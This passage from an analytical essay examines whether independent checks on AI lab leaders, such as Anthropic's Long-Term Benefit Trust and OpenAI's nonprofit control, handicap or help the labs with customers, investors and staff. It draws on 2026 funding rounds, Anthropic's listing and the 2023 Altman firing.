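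An older Menlo survey suggests that safety matters more to customers. Willison (2024) quotes it as finding that 46 percent of organizations that changed models cited security and safety, slightly more than cited price (44 percent) or performance (42 percent). That category combines the security of a customer's data with the safety of the model, and a lab can offer both without a trust. OpenAI's market share also fell from 50 to 34 percent in the year after its board fired Sam Altman. Menlo's explanation was that some customers had moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available, so the drop isn't clear evidence that customers left because of unstable governance.

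TIME reported that Anthropic's clients and investors spent the weekend of that crisis asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. One reason he gave was that even the directors chosen by the trust owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders, which would probably stop them from acting as drastically as OpenAI's board had. So these customers wanted to hear that the check on Anthropic's leaders was unlikely to disrupt the company. A business that has built its products on a model may worry that a powerful board could cause it to lose its supplier.

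Many businesses protect themselves by keeping more than one supplier. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies were testing or using at least three families of models. After two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026, Gartner (2026), which advises technology buyers, recommended designing systems that don't depend on any single model. A customer who can leave has less need to trust the seller. But Wang and colleagues also think switching is becoming more expensive. If so, a credible promise not to exploit customers will be worth more.

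Many buyers have no contact with a lab's board. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Large customers are the most likely to examine governance, since they can afford lawyers to read a charter. Anthropic has about 250 customers that pay it at least $10 million a year.

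### Insurers and purchasing departments

Insurers and professional buyers could make governance profitable even if most customers ignore it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes using insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence to reward safer developers. An insurer might charge less if an independent body could block a dangerous release, and a bank might require such a body before signing a contract. However, public examples of insurers or buyers offering better terms because of a lab's board are hard to find, and the US military, a very large buyer, penalized Anthropic for its limits.

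Insurance may also be unavailable for the worst risks. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Checks like the trust exist largely to prevent such incidents, but a lab can't get a discount for having them if no insurer offers the coverage.

Investors have a similar problem. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners. Of these, 73 percent expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

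Even a well-informed customer would pay for only some of the benefits of caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally pushes those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that won't leak its records, but much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

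Trust can make a lab less careful if customers stop checking on it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as a decision to monitor a developer less often, and finds that safe development lasts only where monitoring takes few resources and penalties are credible. A board could do some of that monitoring for customers if it has the information and is willing to act.

### How much trust would have to be worth

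The contest formula gives a break-even point. A lab that a check slows by 10 percent works at a speed of 0.9 against its rival's 1. If the trust it earns brings in money and staff that multiply its speed by t, it draws level when

0.9 × t = 1, so t ≈ 1.11.

Trust therefore has to raise the lab's effective speed by about 11 percent. A lab that loses a fraction d of its speed must gain d / (1 − d) to break even, so adding a week to a 26-week cycle requires a gain of 3.8 percent. The break-even gain is the same for every value of k, which measures how strongly winning depends on speed.

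| Gain in speed from trust | Chance of winning at k = 1 | At k = 10 | At k = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 5 percent | 49% | 36% | 6% |
| 11.1 percent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 percent | 51% | 59% | 85% |

The lab would probably need more than 11 percent extra revenue, since doubling a research budget is unlikely to double the pace of research. If speed rises with the square root of revenue, the lab would need 23 percent extra. For Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $3.2 billion of that would have to come from business it would have lost without its checks. For a delay of one week in 26, it would be about $1.2 billion. The customer surveys show little sign of an effect that large, though they don't separate governance from everything else buyers care about. A trust that only elects directors may cause no delay, in which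 case any business it attracts is a gain.

Copying would then erode the advantage. If a rival adopts the same check and accepts the same delay, neither lab has an advantage over the other. If the rival can win the same trust with something less binding, such as a policy it is free to rewrite, it gets the 11 percent without the delay, and the first lab is back in the top row of the table. Amodei wants other companies to copy Anthropic, so his strategy could succeed for the industry and still leave Anthropic with no lasting commercial advantage. But checks on leaders are harder to copy than most safety practices. A founder-controlled lab can adopt a new safety test in months, but it can adopt an independent trust only if its founder gives up power, which neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has done.

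## The argument that formal checks change little

The handicap and trust arguments both assume that checks change what a lab does. Some scholars doubt this and expect AI companies to behave much alike whatever their charters say, because they all depend on the same investors, on staff who own shares, and on a few suppliers of computing power. If a trust or board gives way whenever insisting would be expensive, it neither handicaps the lab nor protects anyone.

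### How companies drift away from a mission

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", in which companies drop their social commitments even though many of their shareholders care about them. Suppose a bidder offers $20 a share above the market price for a clean company and plans to make it dirtier. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $2,000 by selling, but she would give up $10,000 to keep the company clean. If her shares were certain to decide the outcome, she would refuse. If the chance of that is only one in a million, the expected moral cost of selling is one cent, so she sells, and so do the others. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control.

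Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist drift with multi-class shares, or with a board like a charitable foundation's. Both measures take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the two labs guarded against the wrong people. It says the real threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. If they are unhappy, they can take away the company's researchers or computers, which a shareholder cannot do by selling shares.

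Startups create superstakeholders because they have little cash and pay people in shares instead. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer, while those with shares gain more from a risky plan that might pay off hugely. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, so a $2 million stake at the first sale was worth about $5.5 million at the second. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

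Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but doing so risked leaving the company without staff or computing power.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls its account of the crisis speculative. Employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because the board explained so little. But they clearly had a large financial interest in his return and enough leverage to get it.

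Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He thinks good governance can help for a while, but Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying that even the most inventive arrangements "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He argues that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down.

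Labs could weaken the pressure from superstakeholders by changing how they pay them. The Harvard chapter discusses giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years, perhaps with a body like Anthropic's trust deciding whether it has met them. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may take much longer than three years to appear. Another idea is to sell bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. Few investors would buy such bonds, so they would probably raise far less than the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised.

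### How the pressure on Anthropic has changed

Anthropic is no longer the cash-poor startup the theory describes. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. It could afford to pay staff more in cash and less in shares. But it still depends on its suppliers, since it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash on hand.

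The takeover threat in Hart and Zingales's theory hardly applies while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Companies have long used such staggered boards to slow hostile bidders.

But Anthropic has given some superstakeholders, its employees, a formal vote. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for the trust's fourth seat, the employees decide, and on the drift theory their shares incline them toward profit. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, sits on that committee, KSL reports, so she has a say in whether to contest the seat that gives the trust its majority. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts controlled companies. The employees might still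 side with the trust, particularly if many joined Anthropic because of its mission.

### Is Anthropic's trust powerless?

The best-known case against the trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked labs' safety practices. He pointed out that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. A large enough majority of stockholders could change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic would not disclose how large. He complained that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, though he accepted that someone might need to restrain it.

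Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and the documents it published with it answered most of his factual questions.

| Stein-Perlman's question | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Has the trust elected directors, and who are they? | Answered: it has the right to fill four of seven seats, and the directors' names are public |
| What does the trust agreement say? | Answered: Anthropic published it in October 2026 |
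| What share of stockholders can abolish the trust? | Largely answered: 85 percent, once the founders' control has ended |
| Could Amazon and Google do it by themselves? | Answered: no, since together they own about 28 percent of the stock, mostly without votes |
| Who would take negligent trustees to court? | Partly open: the company and large, long-standing stockholders have the right, but little reason to use it |
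| Would the trustees defy the company's investors or founders? | Open |

The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. According to the Harvard chapter, stockholders can be expected to act against trustees who harm the company, but not against trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable. The trustees therefore face legal pressure to be lenient.

Stein-Perlman took Anthropic's secrecy as a sign that the terms were weak. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic might also hide strong terms, because they could frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI's crisis. On October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, translated in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust as opaque and able to block major decisions. The prospectus, filed four days later, gave the trustees no authority over strategy or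 daily management.

The published terms weaken Stein-Perlman's suspicion about investors, since the 85 percent threshold is very high. Loops also found that Anthropic's charter before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and that the trust's special shares could be converted into ordinary ones only with the trust's consent. The founders and employees are now a more immediate limit on the trust than outside investors are.

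### Powers that nobody uses

Another commenter objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a president whose vetoes Congress can override still has power, and so does a trust that a supermajority can abolish. The commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it, for instance with a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5 percent.

A check can also work without anyone using it, because managers drop plans that they expect the outside body to block. Suppose a plan is worth G to the managers, and they would lose C in money and reputation if they fought for it and lost. If p is the chance that the outside body blocks the plan and its decision holds, they will go ahead only when

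p < G / (G + C).

If G is $10 million and C is $90 million, a chance of defeat above 10 percent is enough to make them give up. If G rises to $900 million and C stays the same, they will go ahead unless the chance exceeds 91 percent. A weak check can therefore prevent many minor abuses and still fail to stop the largest ones, which its supporters most want to prevent.

Stein-Perlman also noted that stockholders might never need to abolish the trust if the threat of doing so kept the trustees obedient. Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, sees the same effect as a strength. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expects the trust's side to "back off" when investors strongly oppose a plan. He thinks this makes Anthropic's arrangement more workable than OpenAI's, because the trust can push the company in a direction but not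 too far.

Checks may also matter only in rare emergencies. If each year brought a 5 percent chance of an event that called for the trust to intervene, the chance of no such event in three years would be 86 percent. The trust's quiet record since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that it is useless. Staff might also react differently in a real emergency. OpenAI's employees saw no obvious danger in November 2023 that justified firing Altman, but researchers who had watched a model behave dangerously might support a board that stopped it. Tallarita's warning still applies, though, because a board that waits for unmistakable danger may act too late.

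It is also unclear how close OpenAI's board came to winning. In the days after the firing, prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50 percent. One of Stein-Perlman's critics took this as a sign that the board might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. Another commenter replied that the traders may not have known how strong Altman's position was.

### What would settle the question

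The best evidence would be a case in which an outside body imposed and enforced a decision that a lab's managers opposed and that cost the lab a lot of money. If the lab then lost ground to its rivals, that would support the argument that checks are a handicap. If the decision brought in customers or recruits, checks would look like an advantage. If outside bodies keep backing down, or their members lose their seats when they insist, formal checks change little.

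No such decision is publicly documented at a frontier AI lab. There is no public record of Anthropic's trustees forcing anything on unwilling managers, and Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that the arrangement was still untested, although Anthropic (2026), announcing Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Anthropic's refusal of the US military's terms was costly, but its managers chose it.

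In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development, and outsiders could not tell whether the trustees objected. If they agreed with the change, it did not test their power. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, the trustees may seldom disagree with the managers.

Successful pressure could also leave no trace, because managers who expect a refusal may never propose the plan. Lawsuits, leaked minutes or a trustee's public resignation could reveal a dispute. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary from the trustees, which gives them a regular chance to criticize the company publicly.

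OpenAI's firing of Altman met every condition except the last, because the board reversed it within days. Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still in charge, and the board members who worried most about safety are gone.

The closest case outside AI suggests that a company can override a formal check and still lose a lot of money because of it. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare this arrangement with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several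 American states sold Unilever investments held by their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not have caused the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

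## Raising money with and without checks on the founder

If checks on a lab's leaders deter investors, labs with such checks should raise less money or get worse terms. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, because its investors bargained over its structure while a nonprofit controlled it.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

As a pure nonprofit, OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations, far less than it needed for computing power. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company.

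Microsoft invested $1 billion on these terms a few months later, and its commitments reached about $13 billion by 2023. It had other reasons to invest, since it gained access to OpenAI's technology and a very large customer for its data centers.

A cap on returns limits what venture investors receive from the rare, very large successes they rely on to cover their losses. Suppose an investment has a 10 percent chance of returning 50 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. Investors get back five times their stake on average, but with a cap of ten times they would only break even.

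Now suppose there is no cap, but a nonprofit board has a 5 percent chance of blocking the plan that would have made the company so valuable. The average return falls only from 5 to 4.75. Investors should therefore push much harder to remove a low cap than a board, unless they expect the board to intervene often. The same applies to employees paid in shares. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, expects a startup that capped its employees' gains to struggle to compete for talent.

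### What SoftBank accepted

By late 2024, investors wanted OpenAI to restructure. In October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and according to press reports the investors could ask for their money back if it hadn't restructured within two years. In December it proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. OpenAI said that investors investing such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This phrase could have meant removing the cap on investors' returns, ending the nonprofit's control, or both.

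SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The total could fall by half, to $20 billion, if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns. Sam Altman wrote that capped returns had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. The restructuring in October replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock and left the OpenAI Foundation in charge of the board. SoftBank went ahead with its investment and paid the remaining $22.5 billion in December.

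SoftBank evidently cared more about the cap than about who appointed the directors. It could have argued that it hadn't bargained for a company still under a nonprofit, and it didn't. But SoftBank was also OpenAI's partner in a vast data center project, so it may have been more willing to compromise than other investors. It may also have expected the Foundation to interfere rarely, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

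The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. In return it received about 26 percent of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Fried told Gioino that nobody starting from scratch would have picked the resulting structure. In his view, OpenAI did the best it could given its need for funds and its start as a nonprofit.

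Five months after the restructuring, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors' returns were no longer capped by then, but the Foundation could still replace every director.

### Anthropic's private rounds

Anthropic sold investors uncapped shares from the start, so it never had to renegotiate their claim on profits. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation, and another $65 billion in May at $965 billion. About $15 billion of the May round came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. The other investors included Capital Group, T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, all of which invest mainly for financial returns.

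The May round is in one respect a better test of investors' attitudes than the stock market listing six months later. The trust could already elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the supervoting plan would give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time. So investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion when its founders had less protection than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, and the trust had more power than any outside body at either man's company.

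Those investors may have counted on their power to end the trust by a supermajority vote if it became too costly.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each. That was 6 percent above the top of the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

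Anthropic (2026) reported that its public offering totaled $93.5 billion, including shares that existing owners sold. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time. Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees.

Some of this money replaced funding that Anthropic could already have drawn on. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the financing Google had promised for later, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier agreement to buy shares. Excluding those two purchases, Anthropic raised about $105 billion.

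The private buyers also had reasons unrelated to governance for investing. Five of the seven, including Nvidia and Google, sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so some of their money will come back to them as revenue. But the public offering was more than three times as large, and most of its buyers had no such business with Anthropic.

The two sales also give a rough idea of how much investors valued a vote. The seven companies paid $83 for each nonvoting Class N share, the same price the public paid for Class A shares, which have the same claim on profits but also carry votes. If investors had valued the votes, they should have paid more for Class A, but they had little reason to value them because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg cites a warning in the filing that Class A holders' votes will generally not affect the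 result. Class N shares also turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, which further narrows the difference between the two classes.

### How founder-controlled labs pay for AI

Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. SpaceX acquired it a month later in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, then went public in the middle of the year. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale was larger than SpaceX's. Most of SpaceX's business is in rockets and satellites, so neither the money it raised nor its market value measures what xAI is worth.

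The merger illustrates a financial advantage of founder control. Because Musk controlled both companies, he could give his AI lab access to a larger business's resources without persuading an independent board at either one. A trust that controlled most of xAI's board seats might have demanded a better price or refused the deal.

Meta can draw on money from its advertising business. It spent about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, roughly three fifths of the cash its operations generated. In early 2026 it forecast spending another $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Spending on that scale can exceed even Meta's profits, and in October 2025 the company borrowed $30 billion by selling bonds.

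Meta's shares fell about 11 percent in a day that month, after it told investors to expect much higher spending. Zuckerberg went ahead with the spending, and shareholders who disagreed could do little except sell. A chief executive without a majority of the votes might have had to cut back. But Meta can afford this spending mainly because its advertising is so profitable, and Google has a similar advantage under a hired chief executive.

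Founder-controlled startups have also raised large sums with little to sell. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, with no product. Three months later, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, before releasing its first product. Fried and Reiter point out that neither founder gave an outside body power over investors, as OpenAI had. Investors were evidently willing to back well-known researchers without such a body.

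The table compares the main rounds. Meta's figure is for all its capital spending in a year, only part of which was for AI.

| Company | Date | Money raised or spent | Valuation | Who had control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Nonprofit, with capped returns |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | Nonprofit, with capped returns |
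| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI Foundation, no cap |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Trust and ordinary shareholders |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Trust and ordinary shareholders |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (listing) | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Trust and founders |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | Musk |
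| xAI | February 2026 (merger) | No new money | $250 billion | Musk |
| SpaceX | Mid-2026 (listing) | Less than Anthropic's listing | Not comparable | Musk |
| Meta | 2025 | About $72 billion, mostly its own cash | $1.63 trillion in December 2026 | Zuckerberg |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Not disclosed |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Reportedly Murati |

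OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to raise money. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, reports that Anthropic had raised $127 billion by June 2026. Its ratios of revenue to capital imply that OpenAI had raised between $155 billion and $205 billion, and xAI about $45 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay its founder-controlled rival, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the note's estimate of xAI's annual revenue.

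### Looking for a governance discount

A lab can raise a great deal of money and still be valued lower than it would be without checks on its leaders. One way to look for such a discount is to compare valuations with revenue, as Rolfes did in June 2026. Rolfes used annualized revenue, which projects revenue from a recent period over a full year.

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
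| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | None | No meaningful figure |

xAI's ratio of valuation to revenue is weak evidence that investors prefer founder control, even though it is far higher than the ratios at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with strong outside bodies. xAI's valuation comes from its merger with SpaceX, so no independent buyer set it. Companies with little revenue also tend to have high ratios, because investors are paying for their potential. And OpenAI has a higher ratio than Anthropic, even though OpenAI's foundation can replace the entire board and Anthropic's trust cannot.

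Rolfes treated governance as one of five measures of a company's quality, with a weight of 20 percent. He gave Anthropic 8 out of 10 for governance and thought the prospectus could move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. A 5.5 would have reduced Anthropic's overall score from 8.2 to 7.7. If Anthropic's value had fallen in proportion, which Rolfes doesn't claim, the loss would have been about 6 percent.

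Profit margins mattered much more in his analysis. He estimated that Anthropic would be worth $180 billion to $290 billion if its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service) was below 35 percent, and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion if it was above 55 percent. Even a fairly large governance discount would be hard to detect within a range that wide.

The change in Anthropic's valuation between May and November also suggests that growth was the main influence. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, so investors in the listing paid roughly 22 times annualized revenue, compared with 20.5 times in May. Anthropic disclosed the founders' 50.1 percent vote and published the trust agreement in between, but the ratio barely moved. Other news could have hidden an effect, and a quarter's revenue is not quite the same measure as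 the one Rolfes used.

Anthropic's share price changed sharply after the listing, while the trust's powers stayed the same. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the shares closed below $83 as late as November 25. They then rose for six trading days in a row and reached $121.04 on December 3, nearly 50 percent above their lowest close. MarketWatch put Anthropic's market value at that point at $1.58 trillion, slightly below Meta's. That figure seems to be based on fewer shares than the $1.5 trillion estimate at the listing, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the company's value rose.

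### Index funds and shareholder advisers

Some investors object to founders whose share of the votes exceeds their share of the stock. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept new companies with multiple share classes out of the S&P 500 from 2017 until 2023. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, has for several years recommended opposing directors at companies with unequal voting rights. It makes an exception for newly listed companies whose unequal rights end within seven years. Anthropic's founders may give up their control after ten years, but nothing forces them to do so then.

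These policies favor neither checked labs nor founder-controlled ones. They mainly target founders' extra votes, but a trust that elects directors through a special share also departs from the principle of one vote per share. An adviser's recommendation has little effect at Anthropic because the founders can outvote all the Class A shareholders.

Index providers have recently made it easier for very large new companies, whatever their structure, to join their indexes. Nasdaq will add Anthropic to its Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, under rules that let a company join after 15 trading days. SpaceX entered under the same rules. Funds that track the index must buy the shares at the market price, so they can't demand a discount for a trust or for a founder with too many votes. *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that these funds will buy more than $12 billion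 of Anthropic's stock.

Other shareholders have little power to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an outside investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a full year before going to court over the trust agreement, and must keep that share until the case ends. In a company this large, such a stake would be worth many billions of dollars.

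SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the listing and on November 10 urged investors to be cautious. Eight days later, the shares sold above the planned price range. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation. Some may have done so, but enough others bought shares to fill the offering.

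### How much a discount would matter

Even a discount too small to detect could cost a lot of money. If Anthropic's checks reduced its share price by 10 percent, then without them it would have raised about $131 billion from the same shares instead of $117.6 billion, a difference of about $13 billion. By Zinner's account, Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under its contracts, mostly for computing power, in the 12 months after September 2026. The $13 billion would cover a little over two months of those payments.

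That is a handicap, but a modest one for a company with so much cash. A lab short of money would suffer more, because it might have to sell a much larger share of itself to survive. Raising less money also differs from being unable to raise any, which OpenAI feared when it negotiated with SoftBank.

A successful listing can also make the checks easier to use. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model whether the company could afford a 90-day delay. At the current rate, Anthropic's contractual payments over 90 days are about $17 billion. It had $131 billion when it filed and has since added about $117 billion, so it could cover those payments many times over. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, and it can meet those only if its revenue keeps growing, as shareholders who paid $83 or more expect it to.

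### What the comparison can show

Investors have been willing to fund labs with checks on their leaders. OpenAI raised $122 billion with its foundation in control, and Anthropic raised $65 billion before its founders had any extra votes. It's much harder to tell whether the checks lowered the price investors paid, because no founder-controlled lab has the same revenue, growth and models as either company, and nobody knows what investors would have paid for Anthropic without its trust.

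Anthropic's listing is also an imperfect test because it offered investors a trust and founder control together. Some buyers may have disliked the trust but relied on the founders to restrain it, while others may have objected to the founders' votes but been reassured by the trust. A high price doesn't show which arrangement they liked, or whether they cared about either.

Investors may also have paid full price because they expect the checks to do very little. Fried and Reiter describe a built-in conflict at both labs, which take billions from people who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. Investors who expected to give up a lot would pay less. If they instead expect the guardians to go along with management, the lack of a visible discount supports the view that formal checks change little, even though it also suggests that the checks don't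 make it harder to raise money.

OpenAI's listing could be a better test. The company filed confidentially in June 2026, a week after Anthropic, and had not sold shares to the public by early December. Its foundation can choose the whole board, and Altman has no block of votes like the one Anthropic's founders gave themselves. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement should its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. If OpenAI lists on terms similar to Anthropic's with that agreement intact, a large governance discount will look unlikely. If its bankers or investors insist on loosening the agreement first, that will be the clearest sign so far that control by an outside body, as well as a cap on profits, makes it harder to raise money.

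## Hiring and keeping researchers

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated the chief executive it had just fired. The staff had no formal vote on who ran the company, but OpenAI couldn't easily replace them.

### How OpenAI's staff reversed the firing

OpenAI's board had six members, including Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday, November 17, the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By Sunday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

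On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 signatures out of 700 employees, while the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports more than 700 out of about 770.

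Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had fired Altman, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, PYMNTS reported. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to Altman's return. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Many OpenAI employees had money at stake when Altman was fired. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that staff had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase, kept working on the deal, assuming Altman would return. After he did, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more. If current employees had sold all of that stock, they would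 have received about $1.3 million each on average.

### Why a valid decision failed

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the letter meant it had to either reinstate him or be left with hardly any staff.

Suppose the directors value the company under its old leader at 1, and think a new leader with the same staff would make it worth 1 + b. If the firing destroys a share q of the company's value, they should stand by it only when

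(1 + b) × (1 − q) > 1, so q < b / (1 + b).

People deciding whether to fire a leader can accept a loss of up to 23 percent if they think the new leader would make the company 30 percent more valuable. If they expect to lose 90 percent, the company would have to be worth more than ten times as much under the new leader to justify the firing.

Even a board that cared only about safety, and might have accepted the ruin of the company, had a reason to back down. If the directors had stood firm, the researchers would have continued their work together at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority over it.

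Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone also made the threat to resign easier to organize. An employee who resigned alone would have risked a great deal, but each new signature made signing safer for the next person.

The signers rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. They called the existing directors incapable of overseeing the company, but they asked for two new independent directors to lead the board, not for an end to oversight. So the crisis is good evidence that staff can defeat a board they distrust, but weaker evidence that they object to boards with real power.

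### Which labs keep their researchers

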